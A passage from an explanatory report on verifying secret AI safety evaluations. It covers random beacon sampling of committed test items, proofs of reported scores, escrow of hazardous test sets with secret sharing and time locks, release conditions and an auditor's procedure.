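With a 10% chance of detection, the loss has to be at least nine times the gain. Five hidden draws reduce that chance to 0.1^5, which raises the required loss to at least 99,999 times the gain. No realistic penalty is that large, so preventing redraws matters far more than opening a few extra items.

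### Tests of the software

The computation required is negligible. On a laptop, Karamuk and colleagues checked a receipt for 100,000 items in 119 milliseconds and the openings of 10,000 selected items in 316 milliseconds. Each opening adds 291 bytes to the item itself, so the institute's 100 openings would add about 29,000 bytes. The two independently written programs produced matching results for the selection and the anchor rule as well as the encoding.

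The researchers also tested whether three local servers using the live beacon would agree on the sample. They made the list reach some servers later than others. Without an anchor round, the servers disagreed in half of the trials when the delay between the first and last server was 1.5 seconds, and in all of them when it was three seconds. With an anchor round, the servers accepted 807 of 1,890 submissions, and all 807 used the correct beacon round.

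Most of the rejections came from trials in which the researchers held the list back for one to six seconds, or from out-of-date information about the current round. When the software also used its own clock to work out the round, the servers accepted 97% of submissions, and 126 of 140 trials got receipts from all three servers. The other 14 all involved delays of at least 2.5 seconds between servers. This could still be a problem in practice, because an honest institute can fail its audit by missing one required receipt. Selecting with a later beacon round would leave more time.

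These tests ran on one local setup, so they don't show how often delays on the open internet would cause a failure. The agreement tests also used an earlier version of the file format, although its anchor rule was the same. Karamuk and colleagues plan to use NoCherry in the video benchmark mentioned earlier, but they have no results from it yet.

### Checking a score with a sample

Auditors can also use a sample to check whether a reported score is right. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies how they can check a developer's claim about its own model without repeating the whole test. It appeared in September, shortly before the NoCherry paper, and also uses a public random value.

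In one scheme, the developer first fixes the model, the scoring rule and a program that generates test questions. A later lottery result or beacon value supplies the program's random input. Everyone can generate the same questions, but the developer couldn't have known them when it fixed the model. The developer runs the full test once and commits to the results. Each auditor then chooses a few questions at random and reruns them.

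The number of questions depends on how large an error the auditor needs to catch. Suppose she must accept a correct score and reject one that is off by more than ten percentage points, with at most a 1% chance of error at each of the two stages. The developer would have to run 4,239 questions by the paper's formula, and each auditor could then rerun about 180 of them. To catch errors of one point, the developer would need 100 times as many questions, but each auditor only about ten times as many. The developer's work grows in proportion to 1/g² and the auditor's to 1/g, where g is the size of the error. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better.

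They also allow for auditors who score answers differently from the developer, whereas TRUCE's bound assumes perfect judgement. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the auditors and developer disagree completely on 2% of answers and by at most 0.01 on the rest. Their average scores can then differ by up to about three percentage points. The protocol still works if g is more than twice that, or about six points. It can't confirm that the disagreement is this small, so someone has to establish that separately.

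This scheme doesn't suit a secret set written by experts, because its questions are public. It would suit hacking exercises that a program generates, as long as the program and its output are safe to publish. Couteau and colleagues note that the result applies only to the generated questions. If real requests differ from them, the model's true rate of harmful answers may differ too. The result also applies only to the model the developer locked in beforehand. The paper reports no working software.

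For the institute's secret set, the auditors could use the same idea on a smaller scale by regrading the responses to the 100 opened items. The institute would have to commit to its marks before the beacon picked the sample. If it had reported a score of 40% when the true score was 50%, at least 100 of its 1,000 marks would be false, and the chance that the sample missed all of them would be less than one in 10,000. But if it had reported 49.2%, as few as eight marks might be false, and the sample would miss all eight with a probability of 0.43. A sample is therefore a poor way to decide whether a close result is above or below a threshold.

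### Items outside the commitment

The beacon can pick only from the items on the list. Suppose the institute wrote 1,200 items, tried them on an older model and left out the 200 that the model answered most easily. All 1,000 committed items might be excellent, and a random sample would show that they were. The auditors would learn nothing about the missing 200, even if they opened every committed item.

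Election auditors face the same difficulty. A random sample of ballots can show whether officials counted the listed ballots correctly, but not whether the list includes every ballot. Karamuk and colleagues point out that these auditors check the list separately. The institute's auditors could ask for its drafts and the access ledger, and compare them with the committed set. These records would be more convincing if the institute had timestamped them while writing the items.

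A good institute discards many draft items, so leaving some out isn't always dishonest. But it should be able to show that its choices didn't depend on how a particular model answered.

### Dangerous items in the sample

The beacon selects items at random, so it might select the most hazardous item in the set. The institute can't be allowed to replace that item or keep it closed. If ten of the 1,000 items are bad, a sample of 100 will include only one of them on average, so excusing a single item could hide the problem. Karamuk and colleagues therefore count an unopened item as a failure, as financial audit standards do when an auditor can't examine a selected record.

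The institute can instead limit who reads the items. It could show them to cleared experts on its own premises and let the experts publish only their findings. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation can test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Anyone who audited classified items would need a security clearance, which would exclude many of the independent experts whose opinion would carry weight. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration whether independent experts would take part in its classified review of AI models, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

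The institute could also sort its items by danger before committing and use the beacon to draw a sample from each group. If the most dangerous group had 100 items, the auditors could open ten of them, and fewer people would need the highest clearance. If ten of the 100 were bad, the probability that the auditors would open none of the bad ones would be 0.33, about the same as for ten bad items in the full set.

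After an audit, the institute has to decide whether it can use the opened items again. *Benchmarking is Broken* describes PeerBench, the scheme that first outlined NoCherry's audit step. PeerBench shows reviewers small random portions of a test as images, so that they can't easily copy the text. Once it retires a test, it publishes everything and never uses that test for scoring again. But a reviewer can still photograph the images or remember a question, and the institute can't publish a weapons test. It could instead retire the 100 opened items without publishing them and replace them in the next version of its set.

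If the institute kept the same 1,000 items and drew a new random sample of 100 every year, reviewers would have seen about 410 of them after five audits. Replacing the opened items avoids this, but the institute then has to write 100 new ones each year and have experts check them.

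## Holding the test set in escrow for later reveal

The auditors can do nothing until the institute opens its commitment, and the commitment can't force the institute to open it. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in NoCherry, which needs procedures outside the protocol to ensure that the committer discloses anything. A new director might refuse to open a set that now looks embarrassing. The institute might also lose the secret behind its salts, or run out of money and close. Auditors can count a refusal against the institute, but damage to its reputation won't matter once it has closed.

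A public promise to release the test set helps a little. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested models on GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new school arithmetic problems. They promised to publish it in June 2025, or sooner if three open models with different origins reached 95% accuracy, and they encouraged other test makers to make similar promises. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) gives the deadline as the end of 2025, which suggests the terms changed between versions of the GSM1k paper. Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k, has since released a public copy, *gsm1k*, but until then outsiders had to trust the company to keep its promise.

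In an escrow, the institute gives the test set, or the keys to it, to others who release it under agreed conditions. It should write those conditions into the public statement that it timestamps in January, so that it can't quietly change them later.

### What the institute deposits

Companies already use escrow for software. A supplier leaves its source code with a third party, the escrow agent, which hands the code to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements Drafting and Negotiating*, a law firm's guide, recommends depositing everything that a "reasonably technical person" would need to run and maintain the software alone. By the same standard, a competent stranger should be able to check and rescore the March test without the institute's help. That takes two deposits:

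| Deposit | When | What the auditors use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Items with reference answers, encrypted | January | Reading and judging the items |
| The decryption key, stored apart from the encrypted file | January | Decrypting the file |
| Salts, or the secret that generates them, and the encoding rules | January | Recomputing the root |
| Grader code, the software it runs on, and the scoring and exclusion rules | January | Rescoring |
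| Timestamps, certificates and revocation records | January, and after each renewal | Checking the dates |
| Signed transcripts with their salts, encrypted | March | Seeing what the institute asked and what the model answered |
| The mark for each item, and the access ledger | March | Finding where their own scoring differs, and who saw the items |

The transcripts need encryption because a correct response to a weapons question is as dangerous as the reference answer.

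Unless the agent checks the deposit, nobody will notice that the institute has deposited the wrong file, by mistake or on purpose, until the reveal, when the right file may no longer exist. The agent therefore has to compare the deposit with the public commitment when it arrives. The simplest way is to decrypt the file on a computer with no network connection, recompute the root from the items and salts, compare it with the published root, and wipe the computer. The agent can do this without reading any items.

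A matching root doesn't show that the deposit is usable. *Source code escrow*, from the purchasing manual of Virginia's state technology agency (VITA), advises customers to check that the deposited files are readable and to have the software built and tested. The test-set agent could likewise run the grader on the March transcripts and confirm that it marks 400 of the 1,000 answers correct.

Verifiable encryption lets the agent check the file without being able to decrypt it. The institute attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a key that decrypts the file to items and salts that produce the January root. The proof must also show that this key matches a public commitment to it, so that the agents who hold the key can check that they have the right one. Proving every step of the hashing and decryption takes a lot of computation for a large file, though far less than proving a large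 model's answers. An enclave could do the same check with less computation, if the agent trusts the enclave's manufacturer.

### One agent

A single agent is the easiest design to set up. The parties sign a contract, and the agent can use judgement if something unforeseen happens. VITA tells customers to insist on clear release conditions, such as a supplier's failure to meet its obligations or signs of financial trouble. It also notes an advantage to having the customer pay the agent, since a bankrupt supplier may stop paying. A test-set escrow has the same weakness if the institute pays the fee every year. A public body could pay instead, or the institute could pay for the whole period in advance.

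However, the scheme then depends on one organisation. It could lose the key, a thief could steal it, or an employee could sell it. Giving copies to five agents would protect against loss but make theft easier, because a thief could steal the key from any of them.

### Splitting the key among five holders

Shamir's secret sharing, named after the cryptographer Adi Shamir, divides a key among several holders so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it and any smaller group learns nothing. For a three-of-five split, the institute treats its encryption key as a number s. It picks a prime q larger than any possible key and two random numbers, a and b, and defines a curve:

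`f(x) = s + ax + bx² (mod q)`

"Mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. Holder 1 gets f(1), holder 2 gets f(2), and so on up to f(5). The key is f(0), which nobody receives.

With small numbers, let q = 97, s = 42, a = 10 and b = 5. The five shares are 57, 82, 20, 65 and 23. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out where it crosses zero. For the first three, the formula is:

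`s = 3·f(1) − 3·f(2) + f(3) = 171 − 246 + 20 = −55 = 42 (mod 97)`

Two holders can't narrow down the key at all, because for every possible value of s, exactly one curve passes through that value and their two points.

Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of losing its share before the reveal and a 5% chance of leaking it, and that these events are independent. Recovery fails if at least three of the five lose their shares:

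`10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086`

This is about 0.9%. The same calculation with 5% gives a chance of about 0.1% that at least three shares leak. Other splits trade one risk for the other:

| Who can rebuild the key | Chance that nobody can recover it | Chance that enough shares leak to rebuild it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with the whole key | 10% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 0.001% | 23% |
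| Any two of five | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Any four of five | 8% | 0.003% |
| All five | 41% | 0.00003% |

Even if three shares leaked, one person would have to collect all of them and the encrypted file. But the table leaves out the risk that the institute's own copy of the items leaks.

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) permanently lost the result of its online election because decrypting it required all three trustees who shared the key. Gutmann (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, relayed the association's announcement that one trustee had irretrievably lost a key. For the rerun, the association required only two of the three trustees, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. At the loss rate assumed above, that change would cut the chance of failure from 27%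 to 2.8%.

The assumption that holders lose their shares independently is optimistic. If all five store their shares with the same cloud company, one fault could destroy every share. A 2% chance of such a fault would raise the risk of failed recovery from 0.9% to 2.8%. Holders can also refuse to cooperate, which has the same effect as losing a share, or conspire to read the items early, which has the same effect as a leak. The institute should therefore choose holders with different storage, employers and interests, and ask them every year to confirm that they can still read their shares.

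### A dishonest dealer

Shamir's basic scheme assumes that whoever hands out the shares is honest. A dishonest institute could hand out five random numbers. At the reveal, different groups of three holders would calculate different keys, and the institute could blame the holders for damaging their shares.

Verifiable secret sharing prevents this. In Paul Feldman's version, the institute publishes three values, `A = g^s`, `B = g^a` and `C = g^b`, where g is a public element of a group of order q in which discrete logarithms are hard to compute. Holder i checks that:

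`g^f(i) = A · B^i · C^(i²)`

The exponents on the right add up to s + ai + bi², which is f(i), so the two sides agree only if the share lies on the published curve. Holder 3, for example, would compute A · B³ · C⁹. The holders can repeat this check in later years to find damaged shares.

A large quantum computer could calculate the key from the published value g^s. Pedersen's version is safer for items that will stay dangerous for decades, because the institute publishes Pedersen commitments instead of values like g^s.

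Verifiable sharing proves that the holders have shares of the same number, but not that this number decrypts the right file. If the institute doesn't prove that too, three holders can meet once, rebuild the key on an offline computer, decrypt the deposit, compare its root with the public one, and then wipe the computer. This tests the shares, the file and the salts together, but for an hour or so the whole key exists in one place outside the institute.

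### Time locks

Time-lock encryption makes a file readable after a certain period without relying on anyone to hand over the key. One method is a puzzle that takes a long time to solve. According to *Your Trust, Your Terms* (2024), such a puzzle must be quick to create, and using many computers at once must not make it faster to solve. In the original design, by Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, the solver squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers don't speed up the work.

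For example, if n = 253 and the starting number is 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71, and 71 could serve as the key. The creator has a shortcut because they know that 253 = 11 × 23. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10 = 1,024, and knowing the primes lets the creator replace that exponent with its remainder after division by 10 × 22 = 220. The remainder is 144, and 2^144 also gives 71. Even for a trillion squarings, the creator would need an exponent no larger than 219. Real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long so that nobody else can find them.

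*ETHTID* (2021) points out that the creator of a puzzle can only estimate how long it will last, and somebody has to do the computing to solve it. Rivest published a puzzle in 1999 that he expected to take 35 years. Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler report in *tlock* that two separate efforts solved it in 2019. One ran an ordinary processor core for three and a half years, and the other took two months on specialised hardware. An institute that chose a puzzle to protect weapons items for 15 years would have to guess the speed of chips that nobody has designed yet.

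Gailly and colleagues' own system, tlock, uses the drand beacon as a clock. The organisations behind drand jointly hold a secret number S and publish the matching public key, P = S·G, where G is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve. When round R arrives, they publish the signature S·H(R), where H turns the round number into another point. The signature doubles as a decryption key for that round. In simplified form:

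1. The institute chooses a future round R and a random number r. It publishes U = r·G with the encrypted file.
2. It calculates e(P, H(R))^r and uses the result to encrypt the file's key. The function e, called a pairing, has the property that e(x·G, y·H) = e(G, H)^(xy).
3. When drand publishes S·H(R), anyone can calculate e(U, S·H(R)). Both expressions equal e(G, H(R))^(rS), so this recovers the file's key.

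The drand operators don't have to do anything for a particular file, or even know it exists. At one round every three seconds, a date one year ahead is about 10.5 million rounds away.

drand's *Timelock Encryption* lists three limits. If enough operators conspired, they could calculate all future signatures and decrypt everything early. A large quantum computer could also break the encryption. And if the network shut down, its members would delete their keys, leaving files with later dates locked until such a computer existed. The network that drand now uses for this started with 18 organisations running 22 computers, so a conspiracy seems unlikely, but the risk of a shutdown grows over 15 years. drand has already deprecated one earlier network, fastnet, in favour of the current one.

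A time lock's release date also can't be changed once the file is locked. The auditors couldn't open the file early to settle a dispute, and the institute couldn't stop everyone else from reading it on the set date, even if it had learned that an item was much more dangerous than it had thought. Gailly and colleagues note that the sender can restrict a file to one reader by encrypting it with that reader's public key before applying the time lock, so the institute could use the auditors' key. But if that key leaked after the date, anyone who had saved a copy of the file could read it. For hazardous items, a three-of-five split is the better choice because the holders can still decide who may read them.

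### Conditions for release

The release terms should name events that outsiders can recognise, and somebody other than the institute should decide whether they have happened.

A fixed release date needs the least judgement, and the institute can't postpone it. In the running example, the holders release the key to the auditors in January of the following year. But the developer may dispute its score in April, so the terms also need to allow earlier release. If any complaint were enough, a developer could complain after every bad score, and each release would let more people see the items, who might then leak them. The terms could require a specific claim, for example that the institute misgraded at least 20 responses, and give an independent panel 30 days to decide whether to open the deposit. The developer would receive the auditors' findings but not the items.

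An incident may make release more urgent. Suppose the model scored 40%, below the threshold for extra safeguards, and someone then used it in a serious attack. Investigators would need to know within days whether the test had covered the kind of help the attacker received. If the institute had encrypted each subject under a different key, the holders could release only the relevant items.

A regulator or court may order a release regardless of the contract. One order could reach three holders in the same country, so the institute could choose holders in several countries to prevent any one government from obtaining the set alone. That would also obstruct a regulator with a good reason to see the set, and some governments would forbid sending weapons material abroad. The institute should settle this with its own government before January. Without agreed terms, outsiders have to use records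 requests and lawsuits. By September, these had opened the secret US testing framework only "very partly", according to Marcus.

The institute may also retire the set because it has leaked or become too easy. An institute could avoid an audit by keeping an old set officially in use forever, so this condition also needs a final date, like the one for GSM1k. If the institute closes, the holders should release the key to the auditors within a fixed number of weeks.

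### Release to the public or only to auditors

Automatic publication suits harmless test items. It lets anyone check the answers and the scoring, and no one has to choose the auditors. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that once several open models reached 95% on GSM1k, school arithmetic would be too easy to measure progress, so publishing the test would do little harm.

A test of weapons knowledge can still be dangerous to publish after public models answer every item correctly. A person who asks a model has to know which questions matter, get past its refusals and recognise wrong answers. Publishing the test set would give them questions chosen by experts, with checked answers, and nobody could withdraw it afterwards.

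Some hazardous test items become safe to publish over time. For example, a hacking exercise based on a flaw in real software may be safe once nearly everyone has installed the fix. The institute can't know in January when that will be, so someone should review those items before publication instead of relying on a preset date. Items that will remain hazardous should be opened on the release date only to cleared auditors, on secure premises.

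Finding suitable auditors may be difficult. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading AI companies have promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. These evaluators could join a pool of cleared auditors, but they shouldn't audit a score for a company where they work every day. The institute could publish a list of qualified people in January and use a later beacon value to select from it, because the institute shouldn't pick the auditors itself.

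### The auditors' procedure

Once three holders have released their shares, the auditors can work through the deposit in this order:

1. **Check the dates.** They verify the January timestamps and any renewals. They confirm that the developer published its model's hash before the first question, and that the institute timestamped the responses before grading them.
2. **Recompute the commitment.** They rebuild the root from the items, salts and encoding rules and compare it with the public one. They also search the public log for other commitments by the institute.
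3. **Match the transcripts to the items.** Each of the 1,000 requests should contain one committed item, with the agreed settings and a valid signature from the developer. They ask about any gap in the running numbers.
4. **Rescore the responses.** They run the committed grader under the January rules and compare the result with the published 40%. If they get a different score, the individual marks show which items caused the difference.
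5. **Judge the quality.** Experts who haven't seen the model's responses check the reference answers and whether the items cover the danger that the institute claimed to measure. The auditors then calculate a corrected score.
6. **Publish a finding without the items.** They report the checks, both scores, the number of faulty items and any gaps in coverage.

The finding might state that the root and all 1,000 transcripts match and that the original score of 40% is right. It might add that 12 reference answers were wrong and that correcting them raises the score to 40.5%. The auditors can identify the 12 items by their positions in the tree, which reveals nothing about their contents. They can put the detailed reasons in a confidential report and publish its salted hash, so a later audit can check what they wrote.

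The auditors should decide beforehand what to conclude if a check fails. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) recommends a similar procedure for disputes over who owns an AI model. Before releasing its model, each claimant commits to a secret test for recognising it, and an auditor later runs that test with its original threshold. A failed test means only that this evidence doesn't support the claim, and if no valid earlier commitment exists, the result is inconclusive. By the same reasoning, a missing salt would leave the institute's score unverified but wouldn't prove it false. The auditors should say whether they found the score to be unverified or false.

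The public can check the timestamps and the auditors' signatures, but it has to trust the auditors about nearly everything else. The auditors could have compared the wrong file with the root, overlooked bad items or hidden a fault to protect the institute. An enclave could reduce the need for trust by recomputing the root and score and signing the results, but it couldn't judge whether an item about a laboratory procedure was realistic. A second team of auditors, chosen separately, would help most with those judgments. The public also has to trust that the model hadn't seen the items and that the developer released the same model it submitted for testing.

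### Proposals and experience so far

PeerBench, the scheme from Wohnig and colleagues, publishes its tests after a delay. It first retires tests that have no weight in its scores, then the oldest, and publishes the items with the models' responses, the scores and the reviews. Anyone on the platform can then check the items against the hash. A central server stores the records, so it is the only escrow agent. Wohnig and colleagues list mathematics, programming and translation as example subjects. Their rule of publishing everything wouldn't suit a test of weapons knowledge.

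A 2026 forum proposal would put AI models, rather than test sets, in escrow. A company would publish a hash of each model it deploys and deposit an identical copy with an escrow agent. The agent would release the copy on a preset schedule, for example once public models were at least as capable in every area of risk. Outsiders could then confirm which model had produced the company's published safety results.

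In an earlier forum exchange about sensitive evaluations, one participant suggested an escrow organisation that both the evaluator and the developer trust. Each would send it their secret material, and the organisation would run the test on its secure computers, report the score, and then provably delete the model and the questions. Another participant pointed out that moving a huge model out of the developer's systems would be hard, and they discussed sending an inspector to the developer's data centre instead. The escrow arrangement would protect both sides during the test, but deleting the questions would leave auditors nothing to open a year later.

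Arms control has a more detailed plan for hazardous information. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), Philippe, Glaser and Felten consider how North Korea could declare all its nuclear sites without handing the United States a list of targets. They lay a grid of 151,200 points over the country and give each point a leaf in a Merkle tree. Each leaf commits to a description of the site at that point or to the fact that there is none. North Korea would publish the root before talks began, then open individual leaves as negotiations advanced and inspectors visited the sites. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could name the grid point and ask North Korea to prove whether the declaration included a site there.

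Each leaf can also have layers, so that North Korea could reveal the type of a facility first and the number of warheads later. An institute could likewise show a larger group of auditors the topic and danger level of every item while keeping the questions secret. Despite the word "escrow", no third party holds the declaration in Philippe and colleagues' plan, so North Korea could stop opening leaves whenever it liked. The institute could do the same if it had no outside holders.

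There seems to be no public record of a hazardous test set going through the whole process of dated commitment, escrow, reveal and audit, though a government may have done it in secret. The double-blind pilot of August 2026 used confidential benchmarks, but Isaac and colleagues describe no plan to open them later. An institute that wanted to go first could rehearse with harmless items. It would deposit them, refuse to answer any questions, and see whether the holders and auditors could still reproduce its score.
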